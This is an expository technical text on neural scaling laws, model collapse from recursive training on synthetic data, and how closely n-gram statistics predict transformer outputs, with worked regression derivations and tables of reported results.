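Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the test loss of language models fell as a power law in parameters, data or computation, as long as the other two were plentiful. In their Chinchilla study of 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. They estimated $\alpha_N$ at 0.34 and $\alpha_D$ at 0.28. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data and changed these to 0.35 and 0.37, and Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, obtained the same values. At these exponents, it takes about seven times as many parameters to halve the second term, and about seven times as much text to halve the third.

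The exponents depend on the fitting method. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, most of the data exponents lay between 0.3 and 0.6. Leaving out the constant $E$ has a larger effect, and nearly halved the parameter exponent for six models from the Pythia family. An often-quoted exponent of 0.07 from 2020 also comes from a fit without $E$.

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups also disagreed about how to use additional computation. Kaplan's exponents imply that ten times as much computation should go toward a model about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann's Chinchilla study recommended increasing both about equally. Barkeshli and colleagues came close to both answers with the same two-layer transformers, depending on whether they counted the embedding parameters, the table of numbers that turns each token into a vector.

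### A power law from many small directions

Suppose the answer in a regression is the sum of infinitely many uncorrelated inputs, and the $k$-th input has variance $k^{-(1+a)}$. A model that captures the first $N$ inputs perfectly and ignores the rest has the error

$$\sum_{k>N} k^{-(1+a)} \approx \int_N^\infty k^{-(1+a)}\,dk = \frac{N^{-a}}{a}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, a model that captures 100 inputs has an error of about 0.2. The error falls to 0.1 with 400 inputs and to 0.05 with 1,600. Quadrupling the model's size always halves the error that a larger model could remove.

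Other patterns of variance give other error curves. If each input had 1% less variance than the one before, the error would decay exponentially, halving with every 69 additional inputs. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, also examined variances proportional to $k^{-1}\ln^{-2}(k+1)$. The error then falls only as $1/\ln N$, so going from a thousand parameters to a million roughly halves it. This is one of the patterns for which Bartlett and colleagues found benign overfitting with infinitely many directions, so a spectrum that makes exact fits harmless can also make the error fall extremely slowly as parameters are added.

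Real data do show approximate power laws. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) measured the variances along the separate directions of CIFAR-10 images and of tokens from Wikipedia articles, represented by the embeddings of the language model GPT-2. In both cases, the variances followed a power law from about the tenth direction onwards. However, the variances describe only the inputs, not how strongly the next token depends on each direction, which also affects the error.

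A CIFAR-10 image contains only 3,072 numbers, and multiplying them by a random matrix gives more features but no new directions of variation. When Maloney and colleagues also set negative results to zero, as many neural networks do, the power law extended further as they added features. A nonlinear network can therefore use many more small directions of variation than linear regression on the pixels can. The number of images also limits how far the power law extends, because a dataset cannot vary in more directions than it has examples.

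### Limits on size, data and training time

Maloney and colleagues built both limits into a regression model. Its inputs have many hidden directions with power-law variances, and every answer depends on all of them through random weights. The model sees only $N$ random combinations of these directions, for each of $D$ examples. For ridge regression with the best penalty and no noise in the answers, simulations closely followed

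$$L = L_0\left(\frac1N+\frac1D\right)^a.$$

Suppose $a = 0.5$ and there are as many features as examples. Quadrupling both numbers halves the error. Quadrupling only the number of features reduces it by 21%, and even infinitely many features would reduce it by only 29%, because the examples do not contain enough information to use them. In this model, it is best to increase features and examples in proportion, as the Chinchilla study recommended. Maloney and colleagues caution, however, that networks that learn features may behave differently.

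The power law ends once the number of features or examples exceeds the number of hidden directions. Maloney and colleagues knew of no language-model experiment that had reached this point.

Training time adds another limit because gradient descent learns directions with high variance first. It takes about $k^{1+a}$ steps to learn a direction with variance $k^{-(1+a)}$. After $t$ steps, the model has learned about $t^{1/(1+a)}$ directions, and the error from the rest is proportional to

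$$t^{-a/(1+a)}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ the exponent is 1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as many steps but four times as many parameters. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) derived these different exponents for steps and parameters in random-feature models and confirmed them in simulations.

If computation is proportional to parameters times steps, halving the error in this example takes 4 × 8 = 32 times as much computation. The number of steps should grow faster than the model size, which Bordelon and colleagues consider consistent with small differences between the two growth rates in the Chinchilla results. Contrary to Kim and colleagues' results on scarce text, Bordelon and colleagues' theory predicts that one larger model does better than several smaller ones, because averaging only removes random differences between models, whereas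 a larger model also captures more directions.

Lin and colleagues proved a related law for a model that uses each example once, as most language models do. They assumed normally distributed inputs, a linear relationship with noise, and a learning rate that falls during training. Up to constant factors and a logarithmic correction to $D$, the removable error is

$$N^{-a}+D^{-a/(1+a)}.$$

For $a = 0.5$, the predicted exponents are 0.5 for parameters and 0.33 for data. The fitted values in simulation were 0.54 and 0.34. The data exponent is lower than in Maloney and colleagues' formula because a single pass does not extract everything the examples contain.

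This result also explains how larger models can keep improving even though variance normally grows with the number of parameters. With $a = 0.5$ and a million examples, the model learns only about 10,000 directions in a single pass, however many parameters it has. Ignoring constants, noise then adds about 1% of its variance (10,000/1,000,000) to the test error. Stopping after one pass acts as regularisation. Lin and colleagues suggest that language models follow clean scaling laws for the same reason, and note that other researchers needed a more complicated formula for models trained on the same text up to seven times.

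### Testing the theory with a measured spectrum

These models explain why many small improvements can add up to a smooth power law, and why more of one resource stops helping when another is scarce. They do not explain the value of the exponent, which depends on how fast the variances fall and how much of the target lies along each direction. Choosing both freely can produce almost any exponent, so a fair test requires measuring them before comparing the prediction with a loss curve.

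Bordelon and colleagues did this for convolutional networks that sorted images from CIFAR-5M, a much larger version of CIFAR-10, into living things and objects. They calculated the neural tangent kernel at the start of training. The variance along its $k$-th direction fell as $k^{-2}$, and the share of the task not explained by the first $k$ directions fell as $k^{-0.15}$. Dividing 0.15 by $1+2$ predicts that error falls with computation with an exponent of 0.05. The linearised networks followed this prediction closely. At that rate, halving the error would take about a million times as much computation. Ordinary networks, whose features changed during training, improved substantially faster.

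### How feature learning changes the exponent

To explain that gap, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, analysed a two-layer linear network that can change how strongly it uses its initial features but cannot create features outside their span. Suppose that with fixed features the error falls with training time as $t^{-c}$. If $c$ is below 1, feature learning raises the exponent to

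$$\frac{2c}{1+c},$$

which nearly doubles it when $c$ is small. If $c$ is above 1, feature learning can reduce the error but leaves the exponent the same.

The improvement comes from multiplying the two layers' weights together. As the weights in one layer grow, the same change in the other layer has a larger effect on the output, so learning speeds up. On a hard task, where $c$ is below 1, the sum of squared coefficients keeps growing as the network learns more directions, so the weights do too, and training keeps accelerating. On easier tasks this growth levels off.

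The example with $a = 0.5$ is a hard task with $c = 1/3$. For this task, the theory gives the following exponents, with the increase in each resource that halves the error in brackets:

| Resource | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.50 (4 times) | 0.50 (4 times) |
| Training steps | 0.33 (8 times) | 0.50 (4 times) |
| Computation | 0.20 (32 times) | 0.25 (16 times) |

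The exponent for parameters stays the same because $N$ initial features still span only $N$ directions.

The predicted exponents for training time closely matched those measured in deep nonlinear networks fitted to artificial functions and in networks trained on a million synthetic handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, networks with strong feature learning followed the prediction at first and then improved faster. Reweighting the initial features therefore explains only part of these networks' improvement. The theory also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, but language models aren't usually trained with either.

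### Predicting exponents from measured properties of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the scaling exponent for data from two properties of text instead of the variances of fixed features. In their account, more data helps a language model mainly by letting it use words from earlier in the text.

The first property is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$ tokens, falls towards a minimum roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. In a sample of $D$ tokens, random variation in the measured correlations is about $D^{-1/2}$. A model can detect a correlation only if it exceeds this noise, which limits the useful context to about

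$$n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The remaining uncertainty at that distance is proportional to $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, so the removable loss falls as

$$D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

The group measured $\gamma$ and $\beta$ on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText. They then trained transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes and found the observed exponents by fitting the lowest loss reached with any context length, using different numbers of points from the start of the curve.

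| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | Observed exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | Overlaps the prediction in fits to up to 10 of the first 12 points |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | Overlaps the prediction in fits to all 8 points |

On TinyStories, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much text and reduces the removable loss by about 20%. Halving that loss would take about 42 times as much text.

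The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths will fall onto a single curve after rescaling with the measured $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and they largely did. This is stronger evidence than overlapping intervals for a single slope, because many curves have to agree at once.

The prediction depends on neural networks more than is apparent from its formula, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained language models. Counting every long sequence of words would have taken far too much data. Several architectures, including one that is not a transformer, gave similar values, which supports treating $\gamma$ as a property of the text. For WikiText, the researchers estimated $\beta$ only from distances up to about 32 tokens, because correlations fell at a different rate beyond that.

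The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context whose correlations it can detect. Cagnetta and colleagues found support for this at distances of up to 12 tokens, but expect it to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks. Their explanation therefore keeps the idea that strong patterns can be detected with less data than weak ones, but does not treat a language model as regression on fixed features. The useful context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest current models can take in more than 100,000.

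The predicted exponents are much lower than the Chinchilla value of 0.37. The studies used different text and training budgets. The Chinchilla fit also subtracts a constant minimum loss of about 1.8, while Cagnetta and colleagues' rescaling treats the whole loss as a power law. Omitting this constant, which Barkeshli and colleagues warn about, may account for part of the difference.

### Power laws without power-law data

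Barkeshli and colleagues obtained scaling laws from data that contained no power law. They connected 8,192 points with about 53,000 random links and generated sequences by moving from each point to a random neighbour. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. The frequencies of the points, the probabilities of the moves and the spectrum of the network of links all lacked power laws, but loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data.

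Power laws fitted these curves better than exponentials, with about 7 times less squared error for parameters and 24 times less for data. This is a fairly weak test, since other curves might fit just as well. Simple counting also gives a power law for data, without needing a special spectrum. The variance of an estimated probability is inversely proportional to the number of observations, so the expected loss from estimating the moves falls as $1/D$. This does not explain why the transformers' exponent for data was 0.75 instead of 1, or why loss fell as a power of model size.

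Barkeshli and colleagues then made the sequences gradually more like language. For text generated from word-pair probabilities, the exponent for parameters was 0.98. It fell to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, 0.50 for a two-layer one and about 0.5 for real web pages. The exponent for data stayed close to 0.5 throughout. With more conventional scaling of the weights and learning rates, the exponent for parameters on web pages was 0.35. Context length and batch size also differed, but the result suggests that this exponent depends on the training procedure as well as the text.

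Another explanation also assumes a power law in the data but does not use regression. Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network learns separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. If the $k$-th skill has frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$ and a model learns the first $N$, the missing skills leave an error proportional to $N^{-a}$, by the same sum as in regression. A loss curve alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, but losses on individual tokens might. A token that depends on one skill should become easier to predict abruptly once the model learns that skill, while a prediction that combines many directions should improve gradually.

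Word-pair text also offers a way to test Cagnetta and colleagues' explanation. Only the previous token matters in such text, so a longer context cannot help, yet the loss follows a power law in data. Both mechanisms could operate in real language, with models learning short-range patterns quickly and longer ones more slowly. Researchers could tell the two apart by training models on artificial text whose long-range correlations fade at different rates while its word-pair statistics stay the same. The exponent for data should change with the rate of fading if longer context drives the scaling law, but stay about the same if the law mainly reflects how models estimate local probabilities.

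## Model collapse in regression and in language models

Model collapse is the loss of quality that can follow when developers train models on the output of earlier models. In linear regression, the resulting error is easy to calculate. It grows without limit if each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but stays within a fixed multiple of the first model's error if the data accumulate. Small language models show broadly the same pattern. A second regression analysis still reaches a pessimistic conclusion about mixing real and synthetic data, because it defines collapse differently and makes a different assumption about where the synthetic data come from.

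### The original concern

Developers train new language models on text from the web, and language models now write some of that text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, warned that this loop degrades the models. In their simplest example, one fits a normal distribution to $n$ data points by estimating its mean and variance, replaces the data with $n$ new points drawn from the fitted distribution, and repeats. Over many generations, the mean drifts away from the true value and the variance shrinks towards zero.

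The variance typically shrinks even when each estimate is correct on average. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) isolates this effect in a version with a known mean, where each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. With 100 points per generation, the average variance over many runs is still correct after 100 generations, but in a typical run it has fallen to about 37% of the true value. A few runs with very large variances keep the average correct. They also make the expected squared error grow without limit, although almost every run is losing diversity.

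*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same loop for text. Its model estimates the probability of each next token in a given context by counting. If a rare token is missing from one generation's sample, its estimated probability becomes zero and it never returns. A chain of models trained only on the latest output therefore ends up predicting a single token every time. The chance that a particular token is the one that remains equals its original probability.

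Total collapse can take a very long time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, use a similar model to argue that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing it. But their estimate treats all text as a sample from one distribution. A language model has to predict the next token separately in each context, and Seddik and colleagues expect collapse to come fairly quickly in contexts with few examples.

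Shumailov's group also fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles and then repeatedly on its own output. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on real text first rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models also produced text that the first one never would have. Unlike the error in the normal distribution example, the models' error did not grow without limit.

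### Replacing and accumulating data in regression

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of using synthetic data in linear regression. The first model is a least-squares fit to $n$ real examples with $p$ independent, normally distributed inputs of variance 1. Its predictions, plus fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$, become new labels for the same inputs. The next model learns from these labels and produces new ones in the same way, and so on.

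If $\beta$ are the true coefficients and $e_1$ is the noise in the real labels, the first fit is

$$\hat\beta_1 = \beta + A e_1, \qquad A = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

When $n \ge p+2$, the expected excess error is $\sigma^2 p/(n-p-1)$, which is close to the large-sample formula for regression below the interpolation threshold.

Suppose the new labels replace the old ones. Model $G$ then learns from the predictions of model $G-1$ plus new noise $e_G$, so

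$$\hat\beta_G = \hat\beta_{G-1} + A e_G.$$

Each generation keeps all the earlier errors and adds one of its own. The noise terms are independent, so their variances add up, and the excess error after $G$ generations is

$$G\,\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1}.$$

An earlier paper by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already derived this result.

Now suppose the data accumulate. The earlier data on their own would give $\hat\beta_{G-1}$ again, and the new batch on its own would give $\hat\beta_{G-1} + Ae_G$. Every batch has the same inputs, and the new one makes up $1/G$ of the data, so the combined fit is the weighted average

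$$\hat\beta_G = \hat\beta_{G-1} + \frac{1}{G}A e_G.$$

Dividing the new noise by $G$ divides its variance by $G^2$. The excess error is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots+\frac1{G^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1}.$$

However many generations follow, the error never exceeds about 1.645 times that of the first model.

With 50 inputs, 200 examples per batch and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the first model has an excess error of 50/149, or about 0.34. The tenth model's error depends on its data:

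| Training data of the tenth model | Excess error | If the process continues |
|---|---|---|
| 200 examples from the ninth model | 3.4 | Grows in proportion to the number of generations |
| 2,000 examples from the ninth model | 0.98 | Grows with the logarithm of the number of generations |
| 200 real examples and 1,800 from the first nine models | 0.52 | Stays below 0.55 |
| 2,000 real examples | 0.026 | Falls towards zero |

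In the second row, each generation replaces all earlier data but gets one more batch than the last. The error is proportional to $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$, which has no upper limit but takes about 12,000 generations to reach 10. Xu and colleagues show that the error stays bounded even without the real data if the synthetic datasets grow fast enough. For example, when the model estimates an average and each dataset is twice as large as the last, the squared error never exceeds twice that of the first estimate. The datasets must grow faster if the estimates are substantially biased.

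Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, prove that the limit of $\pi^2/6$ holds beyond linear regression, for a wide family of statistical models that includes logistic regression, when the datasets are large. In their analysis too, the inputs come from a fixed distribution and only the labels come from earlier models, whereas a language model generates the context as well as the next word.

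Gerstgrasser and colleagues' derivation also requires more examples than inputs. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Wu and others showing that repeated refitting in overparameterised regression makes the model lose the signal. With $n$ examples and $p$ inputs, a minimum-norm fit recovers on average only a fraction $n/p$ of the signal in its training labels. If there are twice as many inputs as examples, and each generation uses new input values and no old data, each refit halves the remaining signal, leaving about a thousandth after ten refits.

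### Replacement and accumulation in language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both procedures on a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and on Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. They trained each model from scratch in a single pass over TinyStories, which contains 470 million tokens. The model then generated a dataset of the same size, and the group trained a new model either on this dataset alone or on all the data so far. These were the losses on held-out stories from the original collection:

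| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulated data | Fourth, replaced data | Tenth, replaced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Replacement increased the loss at every size, and accumulation did not. The regression predicts this difference, but it also predicts that error rises slightly when data accumulate, whereas the loss fell. The loss probably fell because a single pass had left the first models undertrained, and the later ones trained on four times as many tokens. More training does not explain the advantage over replacement. When the group replaced the old data with a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one, the GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18 by the fourth generation. The regression also does not predict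 that, with ordinary replacement, the loss rises less than linearly with the number of generations.

Replacement did far more damage when the GPT-2 model generated text at a low temperature, a setting that favours the most likely words. The loss reached 5.82 in the fourth generation and 9.85 in the tenth, compared with 1.75 in the fourth when data accumulated. Low temperature systematically removes rare words, so the errors no longer average out as they do in the regression. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that bias speeds up collapse.

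The "real" data in this experiment were stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written in very simple language, so they contained few of the rare facts and expressions that a model might lose. The experiment also covered only a few generations of accumulation, too few to confirm that the loss has an upper limit.

Their image experiment shows that a stable average can hide a loss of detail. They trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them, on photographs of faces. With replacement, the models eventually generated a single face. With accumulation, the error rose much more slowly and the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

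### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied what happens when the dataset grows but a fixed share of it remains synthetic. Call this share $s$, and suppose the synthetic labels follow slightly wrong coefficients. Let $c^2$ be the average squared difference between the predictions of the wrong coefficients and those of the true ones. With many more examples than inputs, least squares finds roughly the average of the true and wrong coefficients, weighted by their shares of the data. The fit is then off by a fraction $s$ of the gap between them, and the excess error is approximately

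$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n} + s^2c^2.$$

Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second. With 50 inputs, $\sigma^2 = 1$, $c^2 = 1$ and 10% synthetic data, the error is about 0.02 with 5,000 examples and 0.01 with 500,000. With real data alone, it would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001. Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem, because the best weight for them approaches zero as the dataset grows.

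Dohmatob and colleagues emphasise that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that improvement eventually stops. This can happen at a very low error. In this example, 1% synthetic data would stop the error from falling below 0.0001, and the ordinary error would reach that level only at 500,000 examples, or 10,000 per input.

In experiments with random-feature models trained on 500 examples, the largest models did best when the synthetic data were good, but medium-sized ones often did best when the data were poor. The theory predicts that poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, though this can reverse beyond the interpolation threshold. At the threshold, the extra error from synthetic data has a peak like the one in double descent.

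Dohmatob and colleagues then trained two-layer networks on MNIST digits with squared error. The synthetic labels came from another network, with added noise. As the synthetic share rose, extra training images helped less, and eventually the error levelled off. This happened whether they kept the first layer fixed and random or trained the whole network. In a separate test on 10,000 to 50,000 images, all with synthetic labels, wider networks did worse.

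For text, Dohmatob and colleagues used BabiStories, a collection similar to TinyStories. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on it, then used the model to write new continuations for the same story openings. Mixing even moderate amounts of this generated text into the training data slowed the improvement of later models. The loss did not level off within the experiment, although the researchers expect that it eventually would.

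Dohmatob and colleagues also trained models with 12, 18 and 24 layers on synthetic stories alone. The deeper models had a lower loss below 10 billion training tokens and a higher one above 30 billion. They attribute the reversal to the interpolation threshold, but repetition could also explain it, because repeated text harms larger models more than smaller ones, even when people wrote the text. Judging by the number and length of the stories, the synthetic dataset contained roughly 4 to 11 billion tokens, so the longest runs probably repeated it several times.

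### Why the two analyses disagree

The table for ten generations of regression is consistent with both conclusions. With accumulated data, the tenth model has an excess error of 0.52, close to its permanent limit. The 1,800 synthetic examples raised the error from 0.34 to 0.52, whereas the same number of real examples would have reduced it to 0.026. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse in their theory as error that grows without limit, so accumulating data avoids it. Dohmatob and colleagues say a model has collapsed when more data fails to reduce its error, and by that definition this model has collapsed.

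Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any increase in error, vanishing variance and the loss of rare cases. By their count, the regression collapses under two of these when data are accumulated and under four when data are replaced.

The analyses also make different assumptions about the source of the synthetic data. For their main result, Dohmatob and colleagues keep $c^2$ fixed as the dataset grows, as if the same flawed model kept supplying a constant share of the examples. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, the synthetic labels come from models fitted at least partly to the real data, so a larger first dataset makes the labels more accurate. Increasing the batch size from 200 to 20,000 examples lowers the upper limit on the excess error from 0.55 to 0.004.

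Dohmatob and colleagues themselves show how much this assumption matters. If each new model learns from fresh real data and the previous model's output, the long-run error is about $\sigma^2p/\big(n(1-s^2)\big)$. When half of the data is synthetic ($s=1/2$), this error is a third higher than if all $n$ examples were real, and it falls as $n$ grows. They doubt that this approach is practical, because it requires a lot of real data and a reliable way to tell it from synthetic data.

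All of these calculations use least squares, but whether the error grows without limit, stays bounded or stops improving depends on which data developers keep and which models generate the rest. The regression has to assume these facts, so its predictions about future language models are only as good as those assumptions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that full replacement is unrealistic, since developers don't delete existing internet data after training a model. Meta, for example, increased its training data from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect error to grow without limit, but they expect models to lose some rare parts of the real distribution.

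### Adding new real data

The original accumulation model adds no real data after the first generation, although people keep writing. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, include new real data in every batch without telling the model which examples are real. They repeatedly estimate the mean and covariance of a normal distribution and keep all earlier data. The estimates converge to the true values exactly when

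$$\sum_t (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the expected synthetic share of the new batch, $n_t$ is its size and $N_{t+1}$ is the total amount of data after adding it. Each term is the share of all the data that is both new and real.

Any constant share of real data satisfies this condition, however small. With batches of equal size, the share can even fall towards zero as $1/\ln t$, but not as fast as $1/\sqrt t$. In Dohmatob and colleagues' setting, the error levels off even with a constant share of real data because the source of the synthetic data never improves. Here, the synthetic data come from the current model, which the real examples gradually correct.

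A small share of real data may be enough for convergence in the long run but far too little for the number of generations that developers train. The mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is synthetic, and more slowly if more than half is. With batches of equal size that are 90% synthetic, the squared error falls as $t^{-0.2}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many at the best rate. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from a different theory that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

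Models also learn from one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network of regressions. They say a model collapses if its error becomes much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. This happens when the model receives data, directly or indirectly, from models with no path to a stable source. A model with a stable source therefore still collapses if it also learns from one that trains only on its own output.

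### Rewriting and filtering synthetic text

Developers often choose or edit synthetic text, and the simplest regressions do not account for this. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with web pages rephrased by a 7-billion-parameter model and with new textbook chapters that the same model wrote from outlines.

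Replacing a third of the web pages with rephrased text let models reach the same loss five to ten times faster on large data budgets. Rephrased text alone did not give this speedup. Textbook chapters alone and a mixture with two-thirds textbook text both did clearly worse than web pages. With one-third textbook text, models overtook those trained on web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens. The best share of rephrased text was around 30%, while small models with little data often did best with less than 5% textbook text.

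These results contradict a general rule that any fixed share of synthetic data makes a model worse. Kang and colleagues' fitted curves predict a lower eventual loss for every mixture than for web pages alone. One reason may be that rephrasing a real document preserves information while improving the style. Another may be the choice of test data. Dohmatob and colleagues test their regression models on data like the real training examples, whereas Kang and colleagues trained on unfiltered web pages and tested on other collections of text. Simple similarity to the test text does not explain the benefit, though, because the web pages were closest to that text in word frequency. Kang and colleagues studied only one generation of synthetic data, so their results do not show whether the benefit would last if later models rephrased the output of earlier ones.

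Filtering can help over several generations. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) compares remedies for medical data. Generating more synthetic data did not prevent deterioration. Filtering the synthetic data for quality gave better images than mixing it with real data unfiltered, even when only 25% of the data were real. The finding about volume does not refute Xu and colleagues' result on growing datasets, which requires a particular rate of growth and estimates with little bias.

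Filtering synthetic data can also reduce the diversity it is meant to preserve. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that judge synthetic data by their own small, unrepresentative samples. A perfect filter would stabilise repeated training, but these organisations discard valid examples that differ from their own, and diversity shrinks towards zero. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies for collapse assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data or has correct labels. A developer who collects text from the web may have none of these.

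## Predicting a language model's output from counts of word sequences

The oldest statistical models of language predict the next word by counting which words followed the same few words in earlier text. Rules built from such counts predict the same next word as a small transformer 68% to 79% of the time, but only if the researcher picks the rule after seeing the transformer's answer. A single rule fixed in advance matches the transformer 44% to 57% of the time. The transformer's predictions most resemble those from simple counts early in training.

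### Markov chains and n-gram models

A Markov chain is a random process that moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An n-gram model is a Markov chain for text. It looks at the last $n-1$ words, called the context, and estimates

$$P(\text{word}\mid\text{context}) = \frac{\text{number of times the word follows the context}}{\text{number of times the context occurs}}.$$

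Andrei Markov worked on Markov chains in 1913, and Claude Shannon applied them to English in 1948. Seddik and colleagues used a counting model of the same kind to study model collapse.

Suppose the whole training text is "the dog saw the cat", "the cat saw the bird" and "the cat ran". The word "the" occurs five times. "Cat" follows it three times, and "dog" and "bird" once each. A bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, therefore gives "cat" a probability of 3/5 after "the". It can also produce sequences that never occur in the text, such as "the cat saw the dog". Starting from "the", it produces the rest of this sequence with probability 3/5 × 1/3 × 1 × 1/5 = 0.04.

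A trigram model predicts the next word from the previous two. After "saw the", it gives "cat" and "bird" a probability of 1/2 each. It has no counts for words after "ran the". A common remedy is backoff, which drops the oldest word, so the model uses the counts for "the" instead.

Longer contexts make this problem much worse. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $3\times10^{23}$ sequences of five words, and most of the sensible ones appear in no collection of text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the realistic limit at $n = 4$ or 5, and illustrates the drawback of a short context with the phrase "London is the biggest city in". A trigram model uses only "city in", so it cannot determine that the next word should be "England" or "the".

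*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) uses an n-gram model with backoff as a proxy to study what happens when language models learn from text that earlier models published. The aim is to find effects that do not depend on a transformer's internal workings, and the paper explicitly does not treat n-grams as realistic substitutes for transformers.

### Transformers as Markov chains

Belkin made a stronger comparison in 2024, telling MIT Technology Review that transformers, despite their complexity, do more or less the same thing at heart as a Markov chain. He did not think this explained everything they can do. He said that learning language this way was "something that, until recently, we thought should not work", so its success showed that people's understanding was incomplete.

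Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that any language model with a limited context window is a Markov chain whose states are entire contexts. They wrote out the full table of probabilities for a small trained transformer with two symbols and a window of three, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states.

For GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, the same table would have about $10^{9632}$ nonzero entries. The model was trained on about $5\times10^{11}$ tokens, so almost none of the possible contexts appeared in its training data. Calling the model a Markov chain doesn't explain how it produces the remaining entries. The comparison is informative only if counts of short sequences can predict the model's output, which researchers can test.

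### Matching a transformer to counted rules

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories and one with 1.4 billion on Wikipedia. He then built several hundred rules from counts in the same training text. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens and can keep a token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. For the context "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed those exact words. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard and counts what followed "the", any one word, and "dog".

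For each token of held-out text, Nguyen looked for the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's. He then checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same most likely next token:

| Rules available | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: back off to the longest sequence found in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best rule that keeps the last few tokens unchanged | 65.2% | 52.7% |
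| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best rule of any kind, including wildcards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the fixed rule could have predicted the transformer's answers in advance. The other methods add more than 20 percentage points in the best case, but they require the transformer's output to choose the rule. For this reason, Nguyen calls his results descriptions rather than explanations.

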